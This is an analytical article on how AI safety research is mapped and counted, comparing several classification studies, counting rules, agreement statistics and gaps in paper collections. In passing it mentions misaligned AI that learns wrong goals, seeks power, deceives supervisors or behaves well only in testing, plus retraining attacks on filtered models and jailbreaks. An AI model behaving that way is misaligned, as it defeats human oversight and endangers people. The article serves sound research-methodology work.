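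Silva and Oduro see the low figure as a sign of whose suffering the field takes seriously. Safety abstracts describe what a model does, with words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", while ethics abstracts name the groups it affects. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the interests of white, middle-class men as those of all humanity. They think safety researchers who speak of protecting humanity have inherited this habit, and so call some harms catastrophes but leave the harms Black people already suffer to a separate field.

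The main alternative explanation is that the figure reflects how researchers word their abstracts and how the study coded them. Under the coding rules, an abstract that mentions only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper about preventing AI from helping to start a pandemic could therefore be excluded from that count.

This rule could affect many papers. About 63% of safety abstracts describe some harm, but only 11% mention harm to people, so roughly half of all safety abstracts describe a harm that the rule leaves out. Many of those harms probably involve people indirectly. For example, instructions for making a poison are harmful because somebody might be poisoned.

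The coding rule does not explain the results on race, though. The subdomain for harm and trustworthiness evaluations explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, yet race is not an important topic in any of its 91 papers. Silva and Oduro describe research showing that alignment training and toxic language filters can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem, even though methods meant to make models safer had caused it. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in safety terms.

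Part of this comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers, since they put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. They acknowledge this and rely more on measures that do not depend on the class, such as the vocabulary of the abstracts. Those measures support the claim that researchers rarely treat racial harm as a safety issue. The 11% figure is good evidence that safety researchers seldom say in their abstracts who would be hurt, but weak evidence about whom the research would protect.

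Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from two ethics conferences and found some of the same divisions. Safety researchers hardly ever involved affected people in their studies and rarely worked on reducing bias. But the text of safety abstracts has become more similar to that of ethics abstracts over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound alike. Researchers in both fields now also write about chatbots, which would make the abstracts more similar even if safety researchers mentioned affected people no more often than before.

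### How much general research helps with a catastrophe?

By both counts, only a small share of conference papers on safety directly addresses named catastrophes. These data cannot show how much of the remaining work would help prevent the same catastrophes, because nobody recorded which scenarios each paper is relevant to.

The papers that help with a problem but aren't listed under it could easily outnumber those that are. The Tracker has 34 papers on scheming and 657 on interpretability. If one in ten of the interpretability papers gave developers a better chance of catching a deceptive model, that would add about 66 papers, almost twice as many as the scheming category holds. One in ten is only an illustration, and the true proportion could be far lower or higher. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which does record such connections, links 26 research agendas to the problem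 of a superintelligent system fooling its human supervisors.

General research probably helps with some scenarios more than others. Red-teaming and safeguards make up about a fifth of the Tracker's papers and a quarter of Silva and Oduro's, and much of this work aims to make models refuse harmful requests. That is directly useful against misuse, but less useful against a model that behaves well only during testing. Better refusals and obedience may also do little to stop people from gradually handing over their institutions to AI systems that do exactly as they are told.

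## How is a paper that serves several threat models classified?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models with very little knowledge of dangerous pathogens. They searched the training data for a list of terms that tend to appear in texts on the subject. In the stricter version of the experiment, they removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. This model did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests, but much worse on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology.

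O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them further on the missing biology. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool.

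This paper bears on at least three threats. A filtered model would give less help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon. A company could release such a model openly with less fear that strangers would retrain it to be dangerous. If the model turned out to be misaligned, it would lack some of the knowledge it needed to kill large numbers of people. The link to this third threat is the weakest, because a misaligned model with internet access could look up what it had never learned.

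*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) discusses using unlearning methods to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, prevent jailbreaks, and correct a model's values.

### One label per paper

The Tracker, like Silva and Oduro, counts each paper under a single subdomain. *Deep Ignorance* could fit under at least four: biorisk (its subject), safeguards (its purpose), adversarial robustness (what its main experiment tests) and alignment training (its method changes how developers train a model). Neither scheme has a subdomain for the safety of open models.

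Silva and Oduro also sort their subdomains into seven groups. The group called "Capability Control & Unlearning" contains only one subdomain, alignment training, so a paper on unlearning would probably be counted with papers on teaching chatbots to follow people's preferences. *Position* (2026) argues that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, and counts data filtering and unlearning as ways to achieve it. The distinction matters for threat models because a model that can't design a virus is less useful to a terrorist, whatever values it has. A reader can't tell how many of the 398 papers on alignment training are about limiting what models can do.

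The choice of label could also change how neglected a topic looks. Silva and Oduro have only one paper under biorisk, so adding *Deep Ignorance* there would double the category and raise their count of catastrophic risk papers from 28 to 29. Adding it to safeguards instead would raise that category from 124 to 125 and leave the catastrophic risk count at 28.

Single labels are popular because the category counts add up to the number of papers and the percentages add up to 100. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey with a pool of 683 papers, also assigns each paper a primary category. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, including the secondary ones that their table leaves out, so that anyone could recount the papers using both primary and secondary labels.

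### How much can the counting rule change?

Suppose a mapping contains ten papers. Four help only with scenario A, two help only with scenario B, and four help with both.

| Counting rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary label, with every shared paper under A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Primary label, with every shared paper under B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Full counting | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Fractional counting | 6 | 4 | 10 |

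With primary labels, A can appear to have four times as many papers as B, or fewer papers than B, without any change in the research. A larger collection wouldn't fix this, because the error is systematic. If a classifier always treats work on pathogens as work on misuse, a mapping of 1,000 papers in the same proportions will still show 800 for A and 200 for B.

Full counting suits someone who works on B and wants to know how many papers to read, because it counts all six. It is less suitable for dividing up a total, because it counts the shared papers twice and the sum comes to 14.

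Fractional counting keeps the sum at ten, but an equal split assumes that a shared paper helps equally with each scenario. *Deep Ignorance* would count as a third of a paper each for misuse, open models and misalignment, even though its results are much more relevant to open models than to misalignment. The split also depends on how many scenarios are on the list. If someone adds scenario C and the shared papers help with that too, each shared paper's count toward A falls from a half to a third, although the paper is as useful against A as before.

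A mapping can avoid choosing a rule by publishing how many papers serve A only (four), B only (two) and both (four). Readers can calculate every row of the table from those three numbers. Longer lists make this unwieldy, since four scenarios have 15 possible combinations, but a file with every paper's labels would serve the same purpose.

### Several places in a tree

*Deep Ignorance* fits at least three agendas in the 2025 Shallow Review, which can list the same work under more than one. These include data filtering, unlearning (which has a subheading for interventions before or during pretraining), and "harm reduction for open weights", which covers safeguards that survive malicious retraining.

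The main advantage of the format is that a reader could find the paper by starting from any of these agendas. But all three agendas belong to black-box safety, so listing the paper under each would count it three times in that heading's total. Full counting can therefore inflate the total for a single heading as well as the overall total.

The Shallow Review gives each agenda only one place in its tree. It puts harm reduction for open weights under "goal robustness", alongside work on how AI agents learn their objectives, although the danger comes mainly from people who tamper with a model. Likewise, someone looking for ways to limit a misaligned AI would have no particular reason to look under data filtering.

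### A score from keywords

Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a score instead of a label in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which studied how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, they selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either field, leaving 6,442.

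They gave each remaining paper a score:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

Roytburg and Miller score each paper by the share of its keyword matches that are safety keywords, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. They call a paper "mixed" if it scores between 0 (only ethics keywords) and 1 (only safety keywords). They found 2,874 pure safety papers (44.6%), 2,959 pure ethics papers (45.9%) and 609 mixed ones (9.5%).

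Based on the safety keywords that Roytburg and Miller print, *Deep Ignorance* would score 0 and strangely count as a pure ethics paper. Its title and abstract contain none of those keywords, but they do contain the ethics keyword "transparency", because O'Brien and colleagues mention it as a benefit of open models. Roytburg and Miller print only about 80 of their 114 safety keywords, so one of the others might match. Their language model would probably classify the paper as safety research, but the score doesn't use that classification.

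The 9.5% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of papers that combine the two fields' vocabularies. A paper with only one matching keyword can't be classified as mixed, even if it is about both fields. But the safety keyword "AI transparency" contains the ethics keyword "transparency", so a simple text search could classify a paper as mixed because of that one phrase.

The score also can't show overlap between threat models within safety research. A paper about both bioweapons and scheming could score 1, the same as a paper about only one of them.

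### Do safety and ethics researchers write papers together?

Roytburg and Miller calculated a similar score for each author and studied who wrote papers together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same camp. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been about 50%.

Some of this large difference follows from the method, because Roytburg and Miller label authors using the same papers that link them. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper counts toward both their scores, so they will tend to look alike even if they met by chance. The study's statistical tests shuffle the labels or rewire the links, so the randomized data used for comparison lacks this built-in similarity. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using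 only the papers they did not write together.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51% of the authors in this analysis had mixed records. Two people with pure records in opposite camps can't have coauthored a paper, because it would have to score both 1 and 0. Every link between the camps must therefore involve somebody with a mixed record, whom the analysis presumably assigned to the nearer camp.

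Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people account for much of the connection between the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration seems to come from how scientists collaborate in general, where a few prolific people connect everyone else.

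The evidence on distance is also mixed. Chains of at most five links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given fellow ethics researcher.

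The study suggests only that people who use one field's vocabulary tend to write papers with others who use it. It doesn't show that the two groups ignore each other's papers, since people can read and cite work by someone they have never written with. It also doesn't show that the groups worry about different dangers.

### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers by their content. One of the two researchers labelled each of 3,555 safety and ethics papers twice, first with categories for the paper's own field and then with a combined list for both fields.

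The combined list showed overlap that separate lists would have hidden. Among safety papers that hardly engaged with AI ethics, 28% of the categories still came from the ethics list, and 17% came from the safety list among ethics papers that hardly engaged with safety. The shared problems include models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers often approach a shared problem differently. With open models, for example, ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable for them, while safety researchers worry more about misuse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's treatment of unlearning shows how hard it is to draw such boundaries. They first describe it as a method found only in safety research, and later as one that both fields use to protect data. Both descriptions make some sense, because similar techniques can remove knowledge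 of pathogens or somebody's personal details.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model read the full text of each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the concerns of both fields. They treated scores of 3 and 4 as high.

| Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
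|---|---|---|
| High | High | 59 |
| Low | High | 72 |
| High | Low | 32 |
| Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |

Only 131 papers (3.7%) scored high on combining the concerns of safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller's 9.5% comes from a different collection, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the stricter test should give a lower figure because a paper can mention both fairness and jailbreaks without explaining how they are related. Most papers never refer to the other field at all (60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers).

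Papers that connect the two fields are more often about values. Of the 59 that scored high on both measures, 31% deal with moral reasoning as a way of making AI safer, compared with 10% of those that scored low on both. None of the 59 deals with robustness to attacks, compared with about 20% of the low-scoring papers. Papers on tamper-resistance, the main subject of *Deep Ignorance*, are therefore unlikely to connect the two fields, even though open models matter to both.

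### Tags for the problems an agenda might solve

A mapping can also record what a line of work is for. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 problems, based on a list by the researcher davidad, and counts the agendas that could help with each.

The most common tag, used for 29 agendas, covers goals that a system learns in training and then applies wrongly in new situations. The tag for the difficulty of specifying human values is used for 24 agendas, and the tag for corrigibility (building systems that let people correct them or shut them down) is used for 6. No agenda is tagged with the worry that any adequate plan would be too complex for people to check.

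The counts add up to 128, but the review has only 74 agendas, so this is full counting again. Because agendas vary greatly in size, the 6 agendas counted under corrigibility can't be converted into a number of papers.

An agenda with several tags may still help with only one scenario. Suppose a system learns the wrong goal, seeks power to pursue it and deceives its supervisors. Those are three of the 13 problems, but they are steps in a single misalignment scenario. None of the 13 covers a person who uses an obedient model to make a weapon, so *Deep Ignorance* could get a tag for an indirect benefit but none for one of its main purposes.

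The Shallow Review's other fields don't fill this gap. Richard Ngo's three-by-three grid classifies research by approach and target case, and the cases differ in how deceptive models turn out to be. *Deep Ignorance* is clearly engineering, but it has no obvious target case, because a terrorist with an obedient model is dangerous in all three.

### Coding a risk by its domain and its cause

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) offers the most promising scheme for separating scenarios, although it doesn't classify technical papers. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents, each of which proposed its own list or framework of AI risks. *Deep Ignorance* would not qualify for the collection, but the scheme can be applied to the dangers that paper addresses.

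Slattery and colleagues code each risk by domain and by cause. The domain is the type of harm or hazard, and there are 7 domains and 24 subdomains. They code the cause by whether a human or an AI system brings about the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The table applies part of this scheme to three scenarios.

| Scenario | Likely subdomain | Who causes it | Intentional? |
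|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Human | Yes |
| A misaligned system makes a pathogen | AI pursuing its own goals, or AI with dangerous capabilities | AI | Yes |
| People gradually hand over their institutions to AI | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Probably human | No |

The domain alone doesn't always identify a paper's threat model. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities, for example, explicitly covers harm by malicious people, by misaligned systems and by systems that fail. Adding the cause separates these. It also separates two papers about pathogens that have different threat models but would both be labeled "biorisk".

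Overlap is still a problem. If a risk belongs to several subdomains, Slattery and colleagues put it in the most relevant one. If either a human or an AI could cause it, they put it under "Other", which also contains risks that arise from interactions between the two and risks with no clear cause. "Other" has 21% of the coded risks, compared with 42% for AI and 38% for humans, but because it mixes these cases, the 21% is not the share of risks that fit several scenarios.

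A document that lists risks counts towards every subdomain in which it names a risk, and the average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of documents. This figure shows how often lists of risks include them, but it doesn't measure how many researchers are working on them.

The groups in DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* could also serve as labels for papers, but they cover only misaligned AI, so a mapping that used them would need to add misuse and gradual disempowerment. No mapping discussed here has applied such labels to a large collection.

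### Who decides what a paper is for?

Each of these schemes requires a person or program to decide which scenario a paper serves. The simplest rule is to use the authors' own description. Slattery and colleagues do this with risks, coding each one as the original document presents it. Under the same rule, *Deep Ignorance* would count towards misuse and open models, because O'Brien and colleagues say they want to help manage the risks of open models.

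Even this rule depends on how much of the paper the coder reads. The abstract of *Deep Ignorance* is about open models, and O'Brien and colleagues explain only later in the paper that filtering could also help with closed ones. If a model resists extensive retraining, that is evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability rather than refusing to use it. A company could include this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The Tracker and Silva and Oduro's study both classify papers from titles and abstracts, so they would miss the application to closed models.

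Authors may also have no reason to mention every use of their work. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test of whether a model has lost certain facts. Researchers choose a set of independent facts the model should have lost, retrain it on some of them and see whether it gets better at recalling the rest. If it does, the information was probably still there. The post gives preventing bioweapons misuse as an obvious use, since removing the facts a model has memorised would remove that route to misuse. A developer worried about a misaligned system could use the same test. Counting only stated motives could leave out that second use, as well as the work of researchers who, as Riedel and Deibel noted, avoid mentioning transformative AI.

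A reader who infers a paper's uses will find more of them, but it is hard to know where to stop, because almost any work on understanding or controlling models could help with almost any scenario, given enough intermediate steps. Two careful readers could also agree on what *Deep Ignorance* says but disagree about its uses because they expect different things of future AI systems. One might say that it helps against a misaligned system, because the system would know less. The other might reply that a system capable of taking over could find the missing biology online.

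This probably explains why the Tracker gave up on scoring relevance to existential risk, which language models judged poorly. It kept a seven-point score for how central safety is to a paper, which is easier to judge because most of the evidence is in the abstract. Judging relevance to a catastrophe also requires assumptions about how people will build advanced AI and what is likely to go wrong. The Tracker used a fairly cheap model, and a stronger one might do better, but this would be hard to prove without an agreed set of correct answers.

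Language models may be more useful for recording a paper's position on a danger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used one to code the 163 papers that scored high on at least one of their two measures. For each risk or method discussed in a paper, the model recorded whether the paper endorsed it, accepted it with conditions, disputed it or just described it. About 71% of the 1,254 codings were endorsements, 26% were conditional and 1.4% were disputes. The same approach would help classify papers by threat model, because a paper arguing that a scenario is unrealistic shouldn't count as work to prevent it.

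A mapping could also record whether each link is stated in the paper or inferred by the coder. For *Deep Ignorance*, the links to misuse and open models would be marked as stated, and the link to misalignment as inferred. Readers who distrust the inferred links could then leave them out and see how much the totals change.

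## How accurate are the labels, and how complete are the collections?

Two classifiers can follow the same instructions and still label a paper differently. Researchers check how often this happens by having a second person or program label some of the same papers. High agreement can be misleading, though, because two classifiers that accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the papers carefully.

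### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each accepted as many papers as before but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 papers is about safety.

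| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 75 | 8 | 83 |
| A rejects | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The two people agree on 85 of the 100 papers. One accepts 83 and the other accepts 82, so by chance they would both accept 68.06% of the papers (0.83 × 0.82) and both reject 3.06% (0.17 × 0.18), which gives a chance agreement of 71.12%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7112) ÷ (1 − 0.7112), or about 0.48. If each person had accepted half the papers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

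The score is low because the two often disagreed about which papers to reject. They both rejected only 10 of the 25 papers that at least one of them rejected.

Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if one label is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, an alternative, estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of papers the raters accept. In the example, q is 0.825, so chance agreement is 28.9% and AC1 is 0.79. Agreement on the same 100 judgements can therefore seem mediocre or quite good, depending on the measure.

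### Checking one model against another

Silva and Oduro had a second language model, Gemma 4 26B, repeat both stages of their classification on samples of 400 and 454 papers. One of the two researchers then read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed about an important label, and decided which model was right.

| Label | Agreement | Kappa | Disputes in which the reviewer chose the study's label |
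|---|---|---|---|
| First screen (keep or drop) | 98% | 0.89 | 12 of 30 |
| Motivation gate | 85% | 0.46 | 29 of 34 |
| Mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 | 25 of 32 |
| Focuses on race | 98% | 0.75 | 11 of 12 |
| Names Black communities | nearly 100% | 0.91 | 8 of 12 |
| Describes racial harm as safety or ethics | 96% | 0.46 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | | | 96 of 131 |

The motivation gate removes papers where safety or ethics is only a side note. Its agreement figures are almost the same as those in the invented example. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 because about 77% of the candidates pass. AC1 was 0.79. The label for harm to people also has 85% agreement, but its kappa is much higher because papers divide more evenly on it.

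Silva and Oduro call the gate their weakest label, but its known mistakes may have only a small effect on the count. If the models disagree on 15% of the 3,172 safety candidates, about 476 papers are in dispute. The reviewer rejected the study's label in 5 of 34 disputes, and at that rate about 70 of the 476 labels would be wrong. This assumes that safety papers have the same error rate as the mixed sample of safety and ethics papers.

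The first screen shows the opposite pattern. Its kappa is high, but the reviewer preferred the second model's label in 18 of the 30 disputes. In all 18, the study had kept a paper that it should have dropped, such as one about statistical bias. The sample had 200 papers that the screen kept, so at least 9% of those were kept by mistake. Silva and Oduro designed the screen to err toward keeping papers, and the gate probably removed many of the wrongly kept ones later.

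The overall figure of 96 out of 131 (73%) covers only the papers that the models disputed. These are likely to be the hardest ones, so the labels could be much more accurate across the whole collection.

### Errors that both models share

If both models put a paper in the same wrong class, nobody looked at it again. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this gap, which could be large because the two models read the same abstracts with the same instructions. For example, if the instructions are unclear about papers on a model's knowledge of nerve agents, both models could label all of them as interpretability, and those labels might all be wrong even though the models agree.

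In the second stage, Gemma also received the class the first model had chosen, so the agreement figures for that stage don't test whether a paper classified as safety should have been classified as ethics or reliability.

One author reviewed all the disputes, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. That author used definitions the two authors had written themselves, and it is unclear whether the models' labels were visible during the review. Both models ran with a setting that lets their answers vary at random, so repeating the study with the same models could change some borderline labels.

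Papers that the first screen wrongly dropped are especially hard to find. The screen dropped 60,916 papers. The sample included 200 of them, and the reviewer found no mistakes among the disputed ones. But if 1% of all the dropped papers were about safety or ethics, the full collection would be missing about 600 papers, and a random sample of 200 dropped papers would still include none of those 600 about 13% of the time.

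The checks are least informative about the smallest topics. Silva and Oduro measured agreement on broad groups of subdomains (85%, with a kappa of 0.83), which is less demanding than agreement on the subdomains themselves. One group includes control, scheming, biorisk and dangerous-capability evaluations, as well as safeguards and harm evaluations. If one model labelled a paper "biorisk" and the other labelled it "safeguards", they would still count as agreeing.

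The second sample also had only about 100 safety candidates. If they were distributed as in the full count, about one would belong to the four subdomains on catastrophic risk. The full count puts 28 papers in those subdomains, but if just 1% of the other 2,154 safety papers also belonged there, the correct total would be about 50.

This kind of mistake is much less likely to erase interpretability's lead. Interpretability has 339 more papers than red-teaming, so about 170 red-teaming papers would have to be mislabeled as interpretability to account for the gap. Random errors would go in both directions and partly cancel out.

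### Comparing two teams' definitions

The strongest available evidence on whether other people would accept the definition is Silva and Oduro's comparison of their labels with Roytburg and Miller's, because using a second model with the same instructions can't test this. Silva and Oduro matched papers by title and found 4,317 in both collections, or 79.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had selected from the shared conferences.

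In the table, each row is a label from the earlier study, and the percentages show where Silva and Oduro put the same papers.

| Earlier label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

These labels come from the first screen. The motivation gate later removed more papers, so the share of the 1,882 in the final safety count is probably below 27.3%.

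Most of the disagreement about which papers count as safety research probably comes from differing definitions. Roytburg and Miller defined safety research for their language model as work that makes advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. The 31.0% in the reliability column, about 583 papers, is therefore what one would expect if both teams applied their own rules correctly.

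The ethics labels also support this explanation. Both teams used language models to read abstracts, and they agreed on 81.1% of ethics papers, where their definitions are similar. If careless labelling were the main problem, the teams should disagree on ethics papers nearly as much as on safety papers.

The 604 or so papers in the last column are harder to explain. Some of the earlier study's keywords are broad, including "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", but its language model should have removed papers that merely contained one of these terms. One model or the other has probably made mistakes, and someone would have to read a sample of the papers to find out which.

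Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety add the reliability class to it. That would raise agreement on the 1,882 papers from 27.3% to 58.3%, which is still far below the figure for ethics.

The comparison also starts from the papers that Roytburg and Miller selected, so it can't show how many safety papers their method missed. Only about 680 of Silva and Oduro's 3,172 safety candidates appear among the matched papers, partly because the earlier collection lacks the NeurIPS and ICML proceedings from 2025, a year when safety research was growing fast. Some of the other missing papers probably contained none of the keywords.

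### The earlier study's own checks

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers, a third of them about safety, a third about ethics and a third about neither. The safety keywords matched 90.7% of the safety papers but also 41.3% of the others, so the team added a language model as a second filter.

The 90.7% is probably too high for safety papers in general. Roytburg and Miller took their test papers from the same surveys they had used to choose the keywords, so those papers were more likely than others to contain the keywords. The 41.3% can't apply to the whole collection, since only 13% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword on either list.

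Two people then checked 120 of the language model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people and give 111 as the number of examples. But 111 ÷ 120 is exactly 0.925, and their figures for agreement with the model (0.91 for 109 examples and 0.94 for 113) also match the number of examples divided by 120. The 0.925 therefore seems to be the fraction of decisions on which the two people agreed, rather than kappa. If about half the papers were accepted, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

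Both teams can show that their classifiers usually follow their own definitions of safety, but they disagree about nearly three-quarters of the papers that one of them called safety. Anyone using either count would learn more from its definition than from comparing the kappas.

### Is the Tracker independent confirmation?

The Tracker's results are much closer to Silva and Oduro's, but its wording is also much closer to theirs. Its safety class is called "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", and theirs is "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment". Both schemes also combine truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI in one class, and they share 17 subdomains.

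Such close matches suggest that one team adapted the other's scheme or that both used a common source. Silva and Oduro say they based their subdomains on published research agendas, and their references do not include the Tracker. The Tracker's prompts are public, and Silva and Oduro plan to release theirs when their paper is accepted, which would let anyone compare the two.

Until then, it is safer to treat the two counts as using nearly the same definition, not as independent evidence for it. Readers can use the Tracker's published reasoning to dispute individual labels, but its makers do not report a measured error rate in their account of the results.

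### The Almanac's error rates

ETO reports that the Research Almanac's classifier has 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall on articles that staff labelled by hand. ETO required each labelling rule to have at least 74% precision, so the classifier is about as precise as the least precise rule ETO would accept.

Multiplying the estimate of 56,000 safety articles for 2019 to 2024 by precision and dividing it by recall would reduce it to about 51,000. That correction is valid only if the test articles resemble the AI literature as a whole, and they almost certainly do not, because staff deliberately included articles from safety-related conferences and workshops.

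ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, compared with 2 or 3% of AI articles in the Almanac. ETO gives an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% for the two classes, so the F1 for articles not about safety must be 88.7%. With the stated precision and recall, those scores are possible only if safety articles made up about that share of the test set.

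This difference makes the number of false positives very uncertain. Among about 2 million AI articles, a false positive rate of 1% would add 20,000 mistakes, more than a third of the 56,000. A rate of 0.2% would add only 4,000. The test does not show which rate is closer to the truth, because it used an unusual mix of articles.

People also found the definition hard to apply. Other researchers at CSET relabelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the original label 75% of the time. ETO does not give a kappa, but it would be 0.50 if half the labels in each set were "safety", and about 0.42 if 31% were.

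The published scores imply that the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the test articles, more often than the other researchers did. It may have learned the habits of the people who wrote its rules, or the 256 articles may have been unusually difficult. Either way, it would be hard to prove that any classifier applies this definition much more accurately, because people disagree on a quarter of the answers.

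### Mistakes that readers found

The 2025 Shallow Review has no measured error rate, and some of its mistakes are known only because a reader complained. The reader, who seems to work at the company AE Studio, objected to the entry for "Neglected Approaches", which covers attempts to find and test overlooked ideas for alignment. All three outputs listed there linked to real work but had made-up titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment".

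The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not seem to exist. Its web address contained "example-critique", so the reader concluded that a language model had generated it as a placeholder. The reader supplied the titles of three real papers and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

The writers had promised to edit the post if readers found errors, but no reply to this complaint appears in the discussion. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the post, the writers answered that they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to their description of how they used language models.

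The invented titles probably came from the models that the writers used to extract details from the pages they had collected. The invented critique is harder to explain, because the writers say they looked for critiques through citations, links and manual searches, none of which should produce an article that doesn't exist.

The false titles do not affect the total of 772 listings, because the three links led to real work. The false critique could do more harm, since a newcomer might think somebody had published an argument against the agenda. One bad entry out of 74 is weak evidence about the others. Checking the titles of 100 random listings against the linked pages would give a much better estimate of the error rate and take an afternoon.

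The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) used the language model GPT-4o to suggest a category for each paper in *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*. One reader doubted some of the categories and reported that interpretability papers from Google DeepMind were missing. IAPS replied that its staff had reviewed the model's suggestions and changed some. It also asked for links to the missing papers to find out what had gone wrong.

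This kind of correction depends on who reads the collection. An interpretability specialist can immediately notice a missing interpretability paper but may not notice that one on multi-agent safety is missing. Gaps probably last longer in topics with few active researchers.

### What the collections leave out

Even perfect labels describe only the documents in a collection. Silva and Oduro left out workshop papers, the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, demonstrations, student papers and "Findings" papers, which language-processing conferences accept for a companion volume. Roytburg and Miller included Findings papers, many workshop papers and one more language conference. They collected 52,604 language-processing papers for the same six years, compared with Silva and Oduro's 14,605.

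The table lists the main omissions. The last column is inference, because the missing work has no labels that would allow a direct comparison.

| Missing work | Where it is missing | Likely effect on topic shares (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop papers | The Tracker; Silva and Oduro | New topics such as control and scheming look smaller |
| Preprints and forum posts | All the conference counts; the Almanac has preprints but not forum posts | Control, theory and multi-agent work look smaller |
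| Dataset and benchmark tracks | Silva and Oduro; apparently the Tracker | Evaluations look smaller |
| Rejected papers | All the conference counts | Topics without standard tests look smaller |
| Articles available only in Chinese | All the mappings | Unknown |
| Unpublished company work | All the mappings | Alignment training and safeguards look smaller |

There is fairly strong evidence that including preprints and forum posts raises the share of theoretical work in a collection. The 2025 Shallow Review includes both, and 8% of its listings are theory. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subdomain in Silva and Oduro's count, makes up only 1.7% of their safety papers. The categories do not match exactly, and the Shallow Review also searched harder for work by people its writers knew, so the true difference could be smaller.

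Roytburg and Miller give two good reasons to leave preprints out: nobody has reviewed them, and many later appear at conferences, so a collection with both versions could count the same work twice. ETO tries to prevent this by merging records that share details such as title, abstract, references and year, but authors often rename their papers. The Tracker's makers could not retrieve the full text of 45 safety papers from ICML in 2026 because the titles had changed so much between the first and final versions. New titles might also explain some of the papers that Silva and Oduro could not match to the earlier study.

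Forum posts are hard to add, even for someone who wants to include them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of papers that a language model labelled. In an update, its author was still working out how to include posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs. A commenter thought that "adversarial robustness" was too broad a category and should be split by type of attack. Narrower categories would help readers but would leave fewer papers in each, so small errors would matter more.

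The Tracker's three conferences rejected 70 to 80% of submissions, and many of the rejected papers were probably published elsewhere later. Reviewers may be harder on a paper about a new problem that has no standard test. If so, conference counts will tend to understate new topics for several years.

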